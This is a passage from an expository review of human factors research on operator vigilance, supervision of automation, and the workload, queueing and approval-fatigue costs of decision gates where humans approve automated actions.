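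Later experiments found much the same pattern. The decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85 percent to 75 in one laboratory, and from around 70 percent to just above 50 in the other two.

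### What a fall in detection consists of

A watcher can miss a signal because they didn't see it clearly, because they saw something and decided not to report it, or because they weren't looking. Signal detection theory helps separate these causes by counting false alarms as well as detections. It measures sensitivity, or how well a person tells signals from non-signals, as d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

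The invented figures below show three ways for detection to fall by about 15 percentage points.

| State of the watcher | Signals detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Wants stronger evidence before reporting | 65% | 4% | 2.14 |
| Tells signals from non-signals less well | 65% | 10% | 1.67 |
| Pays no attention for a fifth of the time | 64% | 8% | 1.76 |

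Becoming more cautious about reporting signals doesn't change an operator's sensitivity, measured as d′. If the operator keeps looking away, d′ falls even though they judge as well as ever when they look, so a simple calculation can make inattention look like poorer perception.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the decrement comes from lower sensitivity or greater caution. In 1977, John Swets found that people consistently became more cautious, while their sensitivity often held steady and fell by about 20 percent when it did drop significantly. A meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues (1995) found a loss of sensitivity in most of 138 experimental conditions. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks produce almost no false alarms to begin with. Because the number of false alarms can't fall much further, a watcher who is only becoming more cautious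 appears to be losing sensitivity.

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) avoided this problem by varying the strength of the signals. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses, in which people failed to respond. But when other researchers applied the method to a large online and laboratory dataset, they found the lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. The cause matters to designers because a clearer display does little for someone who isn't looking at it.

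### What makes it worse

Rare signals are harder to catch, partly because people adjust to how often signals occur. Angus Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggests that watchers expect too many signals at first, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the true number. This is a sensible response to what they have seen, but it makes them miss more signals. People who train with frequent signals do better afterwards, whether signals are then common or rare.

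Performance also depends on the event rate, which is the number of things per minute that the watcher has to inspect, including harmless ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes it as probably the most influential property of the display. People detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when events come at 30 a minute than at 5, even if the same proportion are signals. Irregular events make the task harder still. If readings change every 12 seconds, the watcher can rest in between, but unpredictable changes require constant attention.

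Uncertainty about the signals has a similar effect. People respond faster and more accurately when signals come at regular intervals. If a signal could appear anywhere on a display, they concentrate on the places where it appears most often, so they are more likely to miss it elsewhere.

Memory load can add to the effect of a high event rate. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman (1979), people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone in a burst of noise, which they could do from that sound alone. Others had to detect a tone that was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the usual loudness and the sounds came at the faster rate. By the same reasoning, a control-room display should mark the normal range next to each reading so that operators don't have to remember it.

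See and colleagues found that a high event rate greatly increased the loss of sensitivity when people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, but not when they compared letters or numbers with one.

Adding displays has produced contradictory results. In one of Harry Jerison's experiments, the performance of people who watched three displays at once declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline. Their participants still missed signals throughout, so detection can be imperfect even when it doesn't decline.

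### Why watching is hard work

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that vigilance tasks are mentally demanding and stressful, using workload ratings, stress measures and brain recordings. Researchers had long regarded these tasks as undemanding and blamed the decline in performance over time on understimulation.

The ratings came mainly from the NASA-TLX. In several early studies, people rated vigilance tasks near the upper end of the scale just after finishing them, generally above mental arithmetic, memory search or grammatical reasoning. Mental demand and frustration contributed most to the scores. Scores rose when signals were harder to see and when events came faster, which suggests that people were rating the task and not just their dislike of it. Grier's later average for monitoring, which covers a much wider range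 of work, is lower.

Evidence that monitoring is stressful comes from hormone levels and mood ratings. Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues (1971) compared three hours of watching for slightly brighter lights with three hours of busy work at buttons, levers and pedals. Adrenaline and noradrenaline, two hormones associated with stress, rose in both tasks. In a one-hour simulation of air traffic control by Richard Thackray and colleagues (1977), people felt more bored, strained, irritated and tired at the end than at the start. In another experiment, fatigue ratings rose by 120 percent in 40 minutes. The comparison with busy work is more convincing, because before-and-after ratings alone can't separate the effects of watching from those of spending time in a laboratory.

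A remedy that improves detection may leave the work just as tiring. Joel Warm and colleagues gave some watchers brief puffs of scented air, including peppermint. These watchers detected more signals than those who breathed plain air, but they did not rate the task as less demanding or stressful.

The brain evidence comes largely from ultrasound measurements of how fast blood moves through the arteries that supply the brain. The blood slows as detection declines, which Warm and colleagues took as a sign that mental resources were running down. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, give reasons to doubt such inferences. Blood flow indicates how much oxygen reaches the brain, not how much the brain uses. Local flow changes by 5 percent or less when a person takes up a task, and the brain's total energy use stays remarkably constant. Their argument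 relies mainly on brain scans, but it also weakens the ultrasound evidence, because blood flow may fall alongside detection even if mental resources are not running down.

### Competing explanations

Warm and colleagues are among the researchers who attribute the decrement to depleted resources. In their account, continuous attention uses up limited mental capacity faster than the person can restore it. Grier et al. (2003) argue that depletion explains the high workload and stress of vigilance tasks better than a fall in arousal does. Helton and Russell (2015) add that these resources are specific to controlling thought and attention, not a general store of willpower.

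According to the underload account, people miss signals because the work is monotonous. With too little to do, they become less alert and seek stimulation elsewhere. In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed a variant in which attentional capacity shrinks to fit an easy task and is then too small when demand suddenly rises. Another account is that people miss signals because their minds have wandered.

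A busier task should steepen the decline in performance if the cause is depleted mental resources, but reduce it if the cause is monotony. The results on event rate and memory load favour depletion, while Adams's results from displays with many sources favour monotony. Michel Loeb and colleagues found that greater mental demand improved performance only up to a fairly low level and worsened it beyond that, so each explanation could be right for a different range of demand.

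The accounts also differ on interruptions. People who have exhausted their supply of cognitive resources should need rest, yet Mackworth's watchers improved as soon as the telephone message came. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment in which rewards for good performance kept people engaged in a vigilance task for longer. A supporter of the depletion theory could reply that the watchers had a reserve and tried harder for a while, but this makes the theory difficult to test because, after decades of research, nobody has agreed on an objective definition of a cognitive resource.

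If a person's mind wanders while monitoring, there should be periods when they report nothing, so detections and false alarms should both fall. The lapses in recent analyses fit this pattern. In a driving simulator, Moritz Körber and colleagues found that people monitoring an automated car reported more mind-wandering by the end, while their pupils narrowed and their responses to sounds tended to slow. Their minds may have wandered because of boredom or exhaustion, but these findings don't establish the cause.

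The theory that an operator's mental capacity shrinks during quiet periods is the hardest explanation to isolate. It predicts that the operator will struggle if an emergency follows, but Bainbridge's argument about taking over implies that an operator who had lost track of the process would struggle then too.

*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover all the findings. Chong and Baldwin similarly treat underload and depletion as causes of two kinds of fatigue. Which cause a designer needs to address depends on the console. An extra duty might keep the operator of a quiet plant alert, but an inspector who already judges 30 items a minute has no spare capacity for one.

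### When automation seldom fails

In most vigilance experiments, participants look for signals directly. An operator supervising automation monitors a machine that looks for the signals, and has to notice when it misses one. Because the machine is already looking, the operator has a reason to look less often. Researchers call it "complacency" when an operator checks an automated system too little because it usually works.

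Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation causes complacency. Participants carried out simulated flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft's systems and occasionally failed to deal with a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. Participants in the constant group missed more of its failures. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

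Participants could therefore see the failures, but they missed them when they had other work to attend to and the automation seemed to need little attention. If a manufacturer tests its alarms on people who have nothing else to do, but the real operators also answer telephones and write reports, the test will make monitoring look safer than it is.

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Christin Hart's 2010 master's thesis at MIT, studied operators with the opposite problem, far too little to do. (She is not the Hart who developed the NASA-TLX.) In her experiment, people supervised a simulated network of unmanned vehicles during a mission lasting several hours. An automated planner did most of the work while the operators searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Hart recorded each operator's utilization, the fraction of working time spent handling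 requests and other tasks, and whether their attention was on the mission, divided or elsewhere.

The operators were distracted for most of the mission, and the time they spent attending to it fell from hour to hour. Although Hart varied how much work the mission required, operators tended towards a similar level of utilization, well above what any version required. More activity was associated with better results in searching and destroying, but it interfered with the automation's tracking of targets.

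Low workload did not necessarily reduce performance. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people with a moderate workload in an earlier study. Those who kept their attention on the mission performed better, especially at tracking. The best performers either concentrated intensely throughout or switched between the mission and other things in a way that kept them engaged. Boredom made good supervision harder in this experiment, but some people coped with it, and an average over all operators would not show this difference.

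### Watching a car drive itself

Millions of drivers now monitor partly automated cars without being selected or trained for the job as radar operators are. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an analysis in which drivers of a highly automated vehicle had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is roughly one intervention every two and a half to four hours, compared with 36 signals an hour for Mackworth's watchers.

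Supervising automation can seem more or less demanding than driving by hand, depending on how researchers measure it. McWilliams and Ward report that drivers usually give lower NASA-TLX scores after supervising than after driving by hand, and say they feel less engaged. But response times can suggest that supervising takes more attention than driving, as Stapel and colleagues found with Tesla drivers.

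In a simulator study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), people monitored an automated car and had to report hazards on the road. They detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on, and they rated the work as demanding and stressful. These results match what older laboratory research would predict, but they seem to contradict the low workload ratings in other driving studies.

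The instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. The drivers in Greenlee's study had to keep searching for hazards, so they were actively monitoring. A driver who just sits behind the wheel while the car drives may monitor very little and can accurately report a low workload. The comparison with manual driving also matters, because driving by hand includes steering and braking as well as watching.

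### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

Few jobs consist only of watching a blank dial. Real operators know their process, can often guess when trouble is likely, and have other duties to break the monotony. The signals they watch for may also be larger and last longer than a skipped step. *The vigilance decrement* acknowledges "a degree of unreality" in much of the research and attributes this to the effort to test theories.

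*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) gives this objection some support. The study tested 38 working controllers before and after a shift, and 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. Everyone took a reaction-time test sensitive to lost sleep and wore a wrist device that supplied five physical measures, including heart rate and breathing, which the researchers combined into one index. Performance on the reaction-time test did not decline significantly in either group. The index changed significantly among the trainees (p = 0.004) but not among the working controllers (p = 0.084).

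The controllers left their screens to take the reaction test, and leaving a task can itself restore performance, as the half-hour break did in Mackworth's experiment. The test also didn't measure whether anyone was slower to notice an aircraft at the wrong height. The controllers may still have coped well with their shifts.

The problem was first noticed in the field, which is the best reply to the objection. Mackworth built the clock because trained crews on patrol were missing submarines. Richard Johnson and Donna McMenemy (1989) later had soldiers do three hours of simulated sentry duty in a foxhole position, with pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and a rifle simulator. As the hours passed, the soldiers took longer to detect targets and felt less vigorous and more fatigued. Researchers have also found the decrement in simulations of cyber-intrusion detection, train operation and industrial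 process control.

Simulator studies also have limits. Of the 20 papers on partly automated driving that McWilliams and Ward tabulate, only two cover driving on real roads, and most of the drives lasted less than an hour. Many of the studies tested each driver on a single emergency. People in a simulator might be careless because they know they can't be hurt, but they might also be more attentive than on a familiar commute because they know someone is studying them.

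Laboratory research is a good guide to what makes monitoring harder, but it does not reliably predict how many faults a particular operator will miss. To estimate that number, an assessor has to collect evidence at the operator's own console.

### Signs that monitoring is failing

Slower responses are among the easiest signs to measure. In an experiment by Herbert Jenkins (1958), people responded to flashes of light while watching a clock for double steps. On average, they detected the steps best and made the fewest false reports when they responded quickly to the light. An assessor can use routine events in the same way, for example by logging how long an operator takes to acknowledge ordinary messages at the start and end of a watch.

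A fall in reports of every kind is another warning sign. An operator who stops querying odd readings that turn out to be harmless may have become more skilled or more reluctant to report, or may have stopped looking. Planting a few known faults in a simulator session can show whether skill has improved, because a more skilled operator will still catch them.

The assessor needs to know how well the operator detects test faults at the start of the watch. Teichner (1972) analysed 37 vigilance studies and found that detection during the watch depended mainly on the initial detection rate and the kind of signal. An operator who catches 60 percent of test faults after an hour may have started at 90 percent or at 62. A fall from 90 percent points to a vigilance decrement, whereas starting at 62 percent means the display or the training was inadequate from the beginning. For the same reason, the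 assessor should report results for each part of the watch separately.

Where the operator is looking provides more evidence of attention. Video of the console can show when people turn to their phones or talk to a colleague, and how these periods lengthen over a shift. Frequent small adjustments that the process doesn't need may be an attempt to stay awake. But a person whose mind has wandered may keep looking at the screen, so an assessor should combine the video with response times and short questions about what the system is doing.

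Carmakers have often relied on even weaker evidence. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) examined systems that seven manufacturers released around 2017. Most judged the driver by signs such as touch or force on the steering wheel, and only Cadillac used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's system first warned the driver to hold the wheel, added beeps after about 15 seconds, and withdrew automated steering for the rest of the drive after about 30. A driver could avoid all of this by resting a hand on the wheel, and the car could not detect whether they had seen the lorry ahead.

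## What decision gates cost the operator

A decision gate spares the operator continuous monitoring, but it interrupts whatever they are doing. A single request is rarely very disruptive. Problems arise when there are many requests, and when approving hundreds that were fine changes how people answer later ones.

### The steps of a single request

Suppose an operator in a control room is writing a maintenance report when the software displays a request for approval to open a bypass valve. The table splits the request into steps, with invented times. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once.

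| Step | What the operator does | Seconds | Load on working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the tone while still writing | 10 | Low |
| Leave the current task | Breaks off and notes where the report had got to | 5 | High |
| Rebuild the picture | Looks up the valve, the tank level and recent changes | 20 | High |
| Judge | Compares the proposal with that picture and with the goal | 25 | High |
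| Answer | Presses a button | 5 | Low |
| Resume | Finds the place in the report and picks up the thought | 5 | High |

The valve waits 65 seconds between the tone and the operator's answer. The operator loses 60 seconds between stopping writing and resuming it, and spends only 25 of them judging. A designer who times only the judging and answering will estimate the loss at 30 seconds, half the time the operator actually loses.

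The time an operator spends regaining situation awareness before a decision is easy to overlook because the approval screen doesn't record it. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, measured it separately from the intervention when estimating whether one person could control several semi-autonomous vehicles. The display strongly affects how long it takes. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, had five experienced drone operators check each aircraft's health by comparing 13 readings with a paper checklist, on a screen that showed one aircraft at a time. Each check took about five minutes. An operator who had to do one before every approval could approve about 12 requests an hour and would have no time for other work.

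Interruption research deals mainly with leaving a task and resuming it. Researchers usually measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's next action on the original task. Earlier studies that measured performance on the whole task gave conflicting results, possibly because people sometimes work harder between interruptions to compensate.

Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton explain the lag with their memory for goals model (2002). When someone sets a goal aside, their memory of it fades, and to recover it they need to have rehearsed it or to find a cue. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested the model in three experiments. People took longer to resume after longer interruptions, up to the one minute tested, and after more demanding ones, which leave less opportunity to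 rehearse. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, found the same two effects when they interrupted people solving a simple planning puzzle.

People who get eight seconds' warning of an interruption prepare more and resume faster than people who have to switch at once, although the second group improves with practice. In further experiments, Hodgetts and Jones found that a chance to prepare reduced the time lost, while changing the visual cues during the interruption made it harder to return to the goal. The operator should therefore be able to finish the sentence before opening a request, and the half-written report should stay on the screen unchanged. Remembering their position also helps people resume. They tend to restart close to where they stopped, and a spatial interruption, such as reading a map, disrupts this more than a non-spatial one.

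An operator who needs five seconds to resume a task after each of 40 requests an hour loses only a little over three minutes of that hour. The interruption itself does more harm when the suspended task is continuous monitoring, because the operator can miss a fault that develops during the minute at the gate.

### When requests queue

For a steady flow of requests, utilization (the fraction of working time the operator spends handling them) equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. Forty requests an hour at 60 seconds each take 2,400 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, so utilization is 67 percent.

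This seems to leave a comfortable 20 minutes an hour. But some requests arrive while the operator is still busy with an earlier one, and those have to wait. In the simplest queueing model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, the mean wait before the operator starts on a request is:

mean wait = handling time × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

For 40 requests an hour, this gives 60 × 0.667 ÷ 0.333 seconds, or two minutes. The table shows other arrival rates with the same 60-second average.

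| Requests an hour | Utilization | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds | 0.2 |
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute | 0.5 |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes | 1.3 |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes | 4.2 |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes | 8.1 |
| 60 | 100% | No stable value | Keeps growing |

Increasing requests from 40 to 50 an hour adds 25% to the work but more than doubles the wait. At 60 an hour, the operator has no spare capacity to make up for time lost in quiet moments or to clear the backlog that builds up during bursts.

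The mean wait also doesn't show how long some requests wait. At 40 requests an hour, about one in eight waits more than five minutes. If a timer blocks or allows an action after five minutes, it will sometimes expire before the operator has started reading the request.

The model rests on several assumptions:

- One operator answers requests in the order they arrive and takes no breaks.
- Requests arrive independently of each other, at a constant average rate.
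- Handling times vary at random around the average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- Nobody withdraws a request, and no timer removes one.
- The operator works at the same speed however long the queue is.

The mean wait depends heavily on how much handling times vary. If every request took exactly 60 seconds, the mean wait would fall from two minutes to one. If instead nine requests in ten took 20 seconds and the tenth took seven minutes, the average handling time would still be 60 seconds and utilization would still be 67 percent. But the mean wait would rise to five minutes, because routine requests would wait behind the hard ones. Many gates are probably closer to this pattern than to the exponential one, since most proposals are routine and a few need real investigation.

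Requests in real systems also tend to arrive in bunches, and the model then underestimates the wait. A single failed pump, for example, can affect six proposals at once. The model overestimates the wait when a few machines produce all the requests and each one stops until it gets an answer, because a stopped machine sends no new requests. The queue then can't grow forever, but the machines stand idle.

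The assumption about working speed is doubtful too. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2014), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, describe mental workload as an important factor to include in simulations of this kind. An operator with eight requests waiting may hurry, which shortens the queue but makes the decisions worse.

Researchers commonly credit Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) with a practical limit of roughly 70 percent utilization, above which an operator's performance suffers. Porat and colleagues write that Cummings and Guerlain's work suggested one person could supervise up to 12 highly automated vehicles. A 70 percent limit allows 42 busy minutes an hour. A gate that sends 40 one-minute requests an hour is only just acceptable by that standard, because two more requests, or a two-minute phone call, would bring the operator to the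 limit.

The 70 percent limit is best treated as a warning level, because the queueing formula has no threshold there. The mean wait at 70 percent is two minutes and 20 seconds, and if the process can't tolerate that, the designer has to aim lower. The limit also came from simulated vehicle control, and nobody has shown that it holds for a person reviewing payments or software changes.

Waiting reduces the number of machines one person can handle. A common estimate, which Cummings and Mitchell say was originally intended for ground robots, divides the time a vehicle can run unattended by the time each interaction takes, then adds one. A vehicle that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or ten vehicles per operator. This works only if no two vehicles need attention at the same time. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included waiting times in a simulation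 in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, the predicted number fell by up to 67 percent, which would reduce ten vehicles to about three.

Most of that waiting came from lost situation awareness, meaning that the operator had not realised a vehicle needed attention or was still working out what was going on. Management by exception, where the automation acts unless the operator objects, should reduce queues, but lost situation awareness still lowered predicted capacity by 36 percent. Designers who count only the time operators spend answering will therefore assign too many machines to each person, with or without a decision gate.

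### How often the system should ask

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested the effect of prompting operators more often. Participants supervised a simulated network of unmanned vehicles, as in Christin Hart's study of low workload. An automated planner could produce a new schedule within seconds, but participants received a prompt only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When the planner had a schedule it rated better than the current one, a button lit up green and a tone sounded. Participants could accept, reject or try to modify the new schedule.

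By the five questions, this prompt is a decision gate, because the new plan doesn't take effect without approval. It is a mild one, though, because an unanswered prompt meant only a missed improvement. The vehicles carried on with the last approved plan in the meantime and could swap tasks among themselves without the operator's approval.

More frequent prompts raised workload and lowered the performance of both the operators and the system as a whole. This is unsurprising, since an operator who received a prompt every 30 seconds and spent 20 seconds on each would be busy 67 percent of the time with prompts alone. These operators also had to identify targets in images, approve weapon launches and answer chat messages.

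*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports that at least a third of the operators in the earlier experiment ignored the prompts to replan at set intervals, and that about 35 percent said the planner frustrated them. Cummings and colleagues found that operators who ignored the prompts and kept forcing new plans of their own raised their workload and held back the vehicles' performance. Operators who worked with the planner performed better and had a lower workload. This comparison doesn't prove that following prompts improves performance, because operators chose whether to follow them, and those with video game experience tended to cooperate more.

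Infrequent prompts caused a different problem. When prompts came 120 seconds apart, operators generally asked for new plans before the next prompt. Clare and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been bored.

In the follow-up experiment, 29 operators each did three 15-minute missions that began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could use a dial to choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but mostly stayed near the starting interval. The median interval over the whole mission was 30 seconds in missions that began at 30 seconds, and 93 seconds in those that began at 120.

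Workload no longer differed significantly between the starting rates, either in utilization or in the operators' own ratings. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people moderate their workload. The evidence is indirect, because it relies on one experiment finding a significant difference and another not finding one. The sample of 29 people is also small for showing that workloads were equal.

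Performance still depended on the starting rate. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the prompts started at 30-second intervals, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when the prompts started at 45-second intervals. Yet the starting rate did not significantly affect how often, on average, operators actually looked at new plans, or how busy they were. The prompts themselves may have hurt performance, since a tone and a green button pull attention away from a target image even when the operator does not respond, but Clare and colleagues didn't test this directly.

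People tend to keep a prompting rate close to the one they are given, so designers still have to choose the default carefully even when operators can adjust it. The best of these three rates, 45 seconds, was tested in one simulated mission and may not be the best for others.

### Consenting to the wrong action

An operator can have time for every request and still approve actions that defeat their own purpose. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic controllers). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught before letting the automation proceed.

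There were two kinds of conflict. In some descents, the clearance itself contained goals that the aircraft could not meet together. A hypothetical example is an instruction to slow down early and also to reach a point sooner than the lower speed allows. In other descents, the clearance was sound but the automated flight systems carried it out inappropriately.

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, and so did not stop or correct what the automation proposed. They did worse under time pressure. They were particularly poor at noticing faults in how the automation would carry out a clearance, and were most likely to miss these faults when the automation did more than they expected.

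The last result fits how people check a proposal. A pilot who has asked for a descent to 10,000 feet looks for 10,000 on the display and finds it. If the system will also drop a speed limit that the pilot entered earlier, the pilot can find the right altitude and still approve a change they would have refused. To notice the unexpected change, the pilot has to predict what the system will do and compare the display with that prediction. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to the difficulty of forming these expectations, combined with poor feedback from the system.

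Forming expectations is hard even for trained crews. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2000), Olson describes surveys in which most pilots said that the automation had surprised them. Pilots may also be unable to recall a rule they have learned when it applies, especially for actions they seldom perform. The same entry can have very different effects in different modes. Olson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the active mode treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The crew was giving an instruction rather than approving a request, but an approval screen that showed only the number would have been ambiguous in the same way.

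Time pressure makes this worse because the quickest check is whether the requested item is there. Looking for side effects takes longer, so an operator in a hurry is likely to drop that check first. A long queue creates the same pressure, even when each action could safely wait.

The experiment had few pilots and far more conflicts than a normal week of flying. Pilots who meet a conflict in every descent have reason to become suspicious, so they may have performed better than they would in normal flying. The experiment also tested only consent, so it can't show whether the pilots would have done better with a veto.

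### Why approval becomes automatic

A gate that receives only a few easy requests an hour can also fail if nearly all of them deserve approval. The evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in a jumble of overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. At the lower rate, they also decided much more quickly that no tool was there. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

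At a gate, the target is a request the operator should refuse. An operator who receives 40 requests an hour sees 320 in an eight-hour shift, including about three bad ones if 1 percent are bad. At a miss rate of 30 percent, the operator would approve roughly one bad request per shift, compared with one every four or five shifts at 7 percent. The comparison is loose because judging a proposed action differs from finding a shape in a picture, but both tasks involve many cases in which the right answer is nearly always the same.

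The effect is much stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. So an operator who reliably rejects a familiar kind of mistake may still approve a rare one.

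Neither training nor resolving to be careful removes the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it affects both radiologists and airport security officers. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they respond to rare targets.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading account, in which people demand more evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner when targets become rare. An earlier meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz supports the first part, because it found that people's willingness to say "yes" changed, with no loss in their ability to tell targets from other things.

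Some misses are slips in which people press the usual key too quickly after a long run of identical answers. They can catch these mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last answer. An "undo" button would therefore help with slips if the action is reversible, but not when the operator never saw the problem.

A recent experiment points to mind-wandering instead. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups. This was a single online study that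 relied on self-reports, with only 27 people in the rare-target group. If the result holds up, gates have part of the problem they are supposed to avoid, since an operator's mind can wander during a long series of requests as well as during a long watch.

Feedback seems to matter too. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. With feedback, a searcher repeatedly gets confirmation that nothing was there. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead started to count borderline cases as targets. Many approval gates resemble the tasks with feedback. The operator approves hundreds of actions and sees each one succeed, while the harm from a bad approval may appear weeks later or in another department. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though,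 because Dewis and colleagues gave none and still found the effect.

People also notice the prompt itself less when they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. When Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings, activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. If a request looks the same every time, the operator can easily miss the one line that has changed. At a gate, this leads to approval fatigue, in which operators pay less attention to what they are approving after many similar requests.

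Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors can usually override the warnings. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

These rates don't show how many of the overrides were mistakes. Suppose 5 alerts in every 100 matter. A doctor who reads them all carefully overrides the other 95. A second doctor who overrides 95 in 100 at random has the same rate, but on average overrides nearly all of the five that matter. Telling the two doctors apart requires checking what happened to those five alerts. High approval rates for the prompts of AI coding agents are ambiguous in the same way.

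The example also shows why irrelevant alerts do harm even when a doctor correctly dismisses them. They take time and make important alerts a smaller share of what the doctor sees. Adding a low-value request to a gate can therefore weaken the operator's response to existing requests.

### Overload and unthinking approval

A gate that gives the operator more requests than they can judge needs a different remedy from one where the operator has time to judge the requests but no longer does. Both problems lead to bad approvals, so bad approvals alone don't show which problem a gate has. The following signs help tell them apart.

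| Where to look | Too many requests | Answers without thought |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Grows in busy periods, and some requests expire | Short, even in busy periods |
| Time per answer | Drops when others are waiting and recovers afterwards | Short all day, and as short for hard requests as for easy ones |
| Supporting evidence | Operator opens it in quiet periods and skips it in busy ones | Operator rarely opens it |
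| Refusals and changes | Become rarer as the queue grows | Rare at all times, even for requests with obvious faults |
| Workload ratings | High, especially for time pressure | Low |
| Questions afterwards | Operator can explain the decisions made in quiet periods | Operator can't say what they approved |

Answer times are the easiest of these to collect. If a request contains 300 words and the operator reads 240 words a minute, reading it takes 75 seconds, so an operator who approves it after four seconds hasn't read it. The operator may still have had a good reason to approve it, such as having already discussed the change with a colleague. Such reasons could explain one quick answer, but they are unlikely to explain a month in which the operator spends the same four seconds on the longest and riskiest requests as on trivial ones.

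Slow answers can also come from inattention rather than care. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people took longer to report that no target was present when their minds had wandered. An assessor therefore needs some evidence of what the operator looked at, as well as response times.

Overload can also lead operators to approve requests without reading them, which improves the usual statistics. Suppose the operator with 40 requests an hour falls behind and starts approving each one in five seconds. Utilization drops from 67 percent to under 6, and the queue disappears. A manager who sees only those figures might conclude that the operator has room for more work. Although too many requests caused the problem, the symptoms now match those in the right-hand column.

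Records from the gate's first weeks can help distinguish the two histories. If answer times fell as requests increased, the number of requests is the likely cause, and the remedy is fewer requests or more people. If answer times fell while the number of requests stayed the same, the operator has probably learned that approval is nearly always right. Extra staff won't help much in that case, because they would soon learn the same thing. The designer has to change which actions need approval or how the evidence is presented. As with monitoring, planting a few faults will show whether a faster operator has become careless or just more skilled.

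## Experiments that compare approval, veto and monitoring directly

Most of the evidence on monitoring and on answering requests comes from separate experiments, with different people doing different tasks. To find out which suits a particular system better, researchers have to run the same task under both. Only a handful have done so, mostly with simulated unmanned aircraft. Their experiments mainly compare management by consent (a decision gate) with management by exception (a veto window), and provide less evidence about continuous monitoring.

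### Manual control, consent and exception

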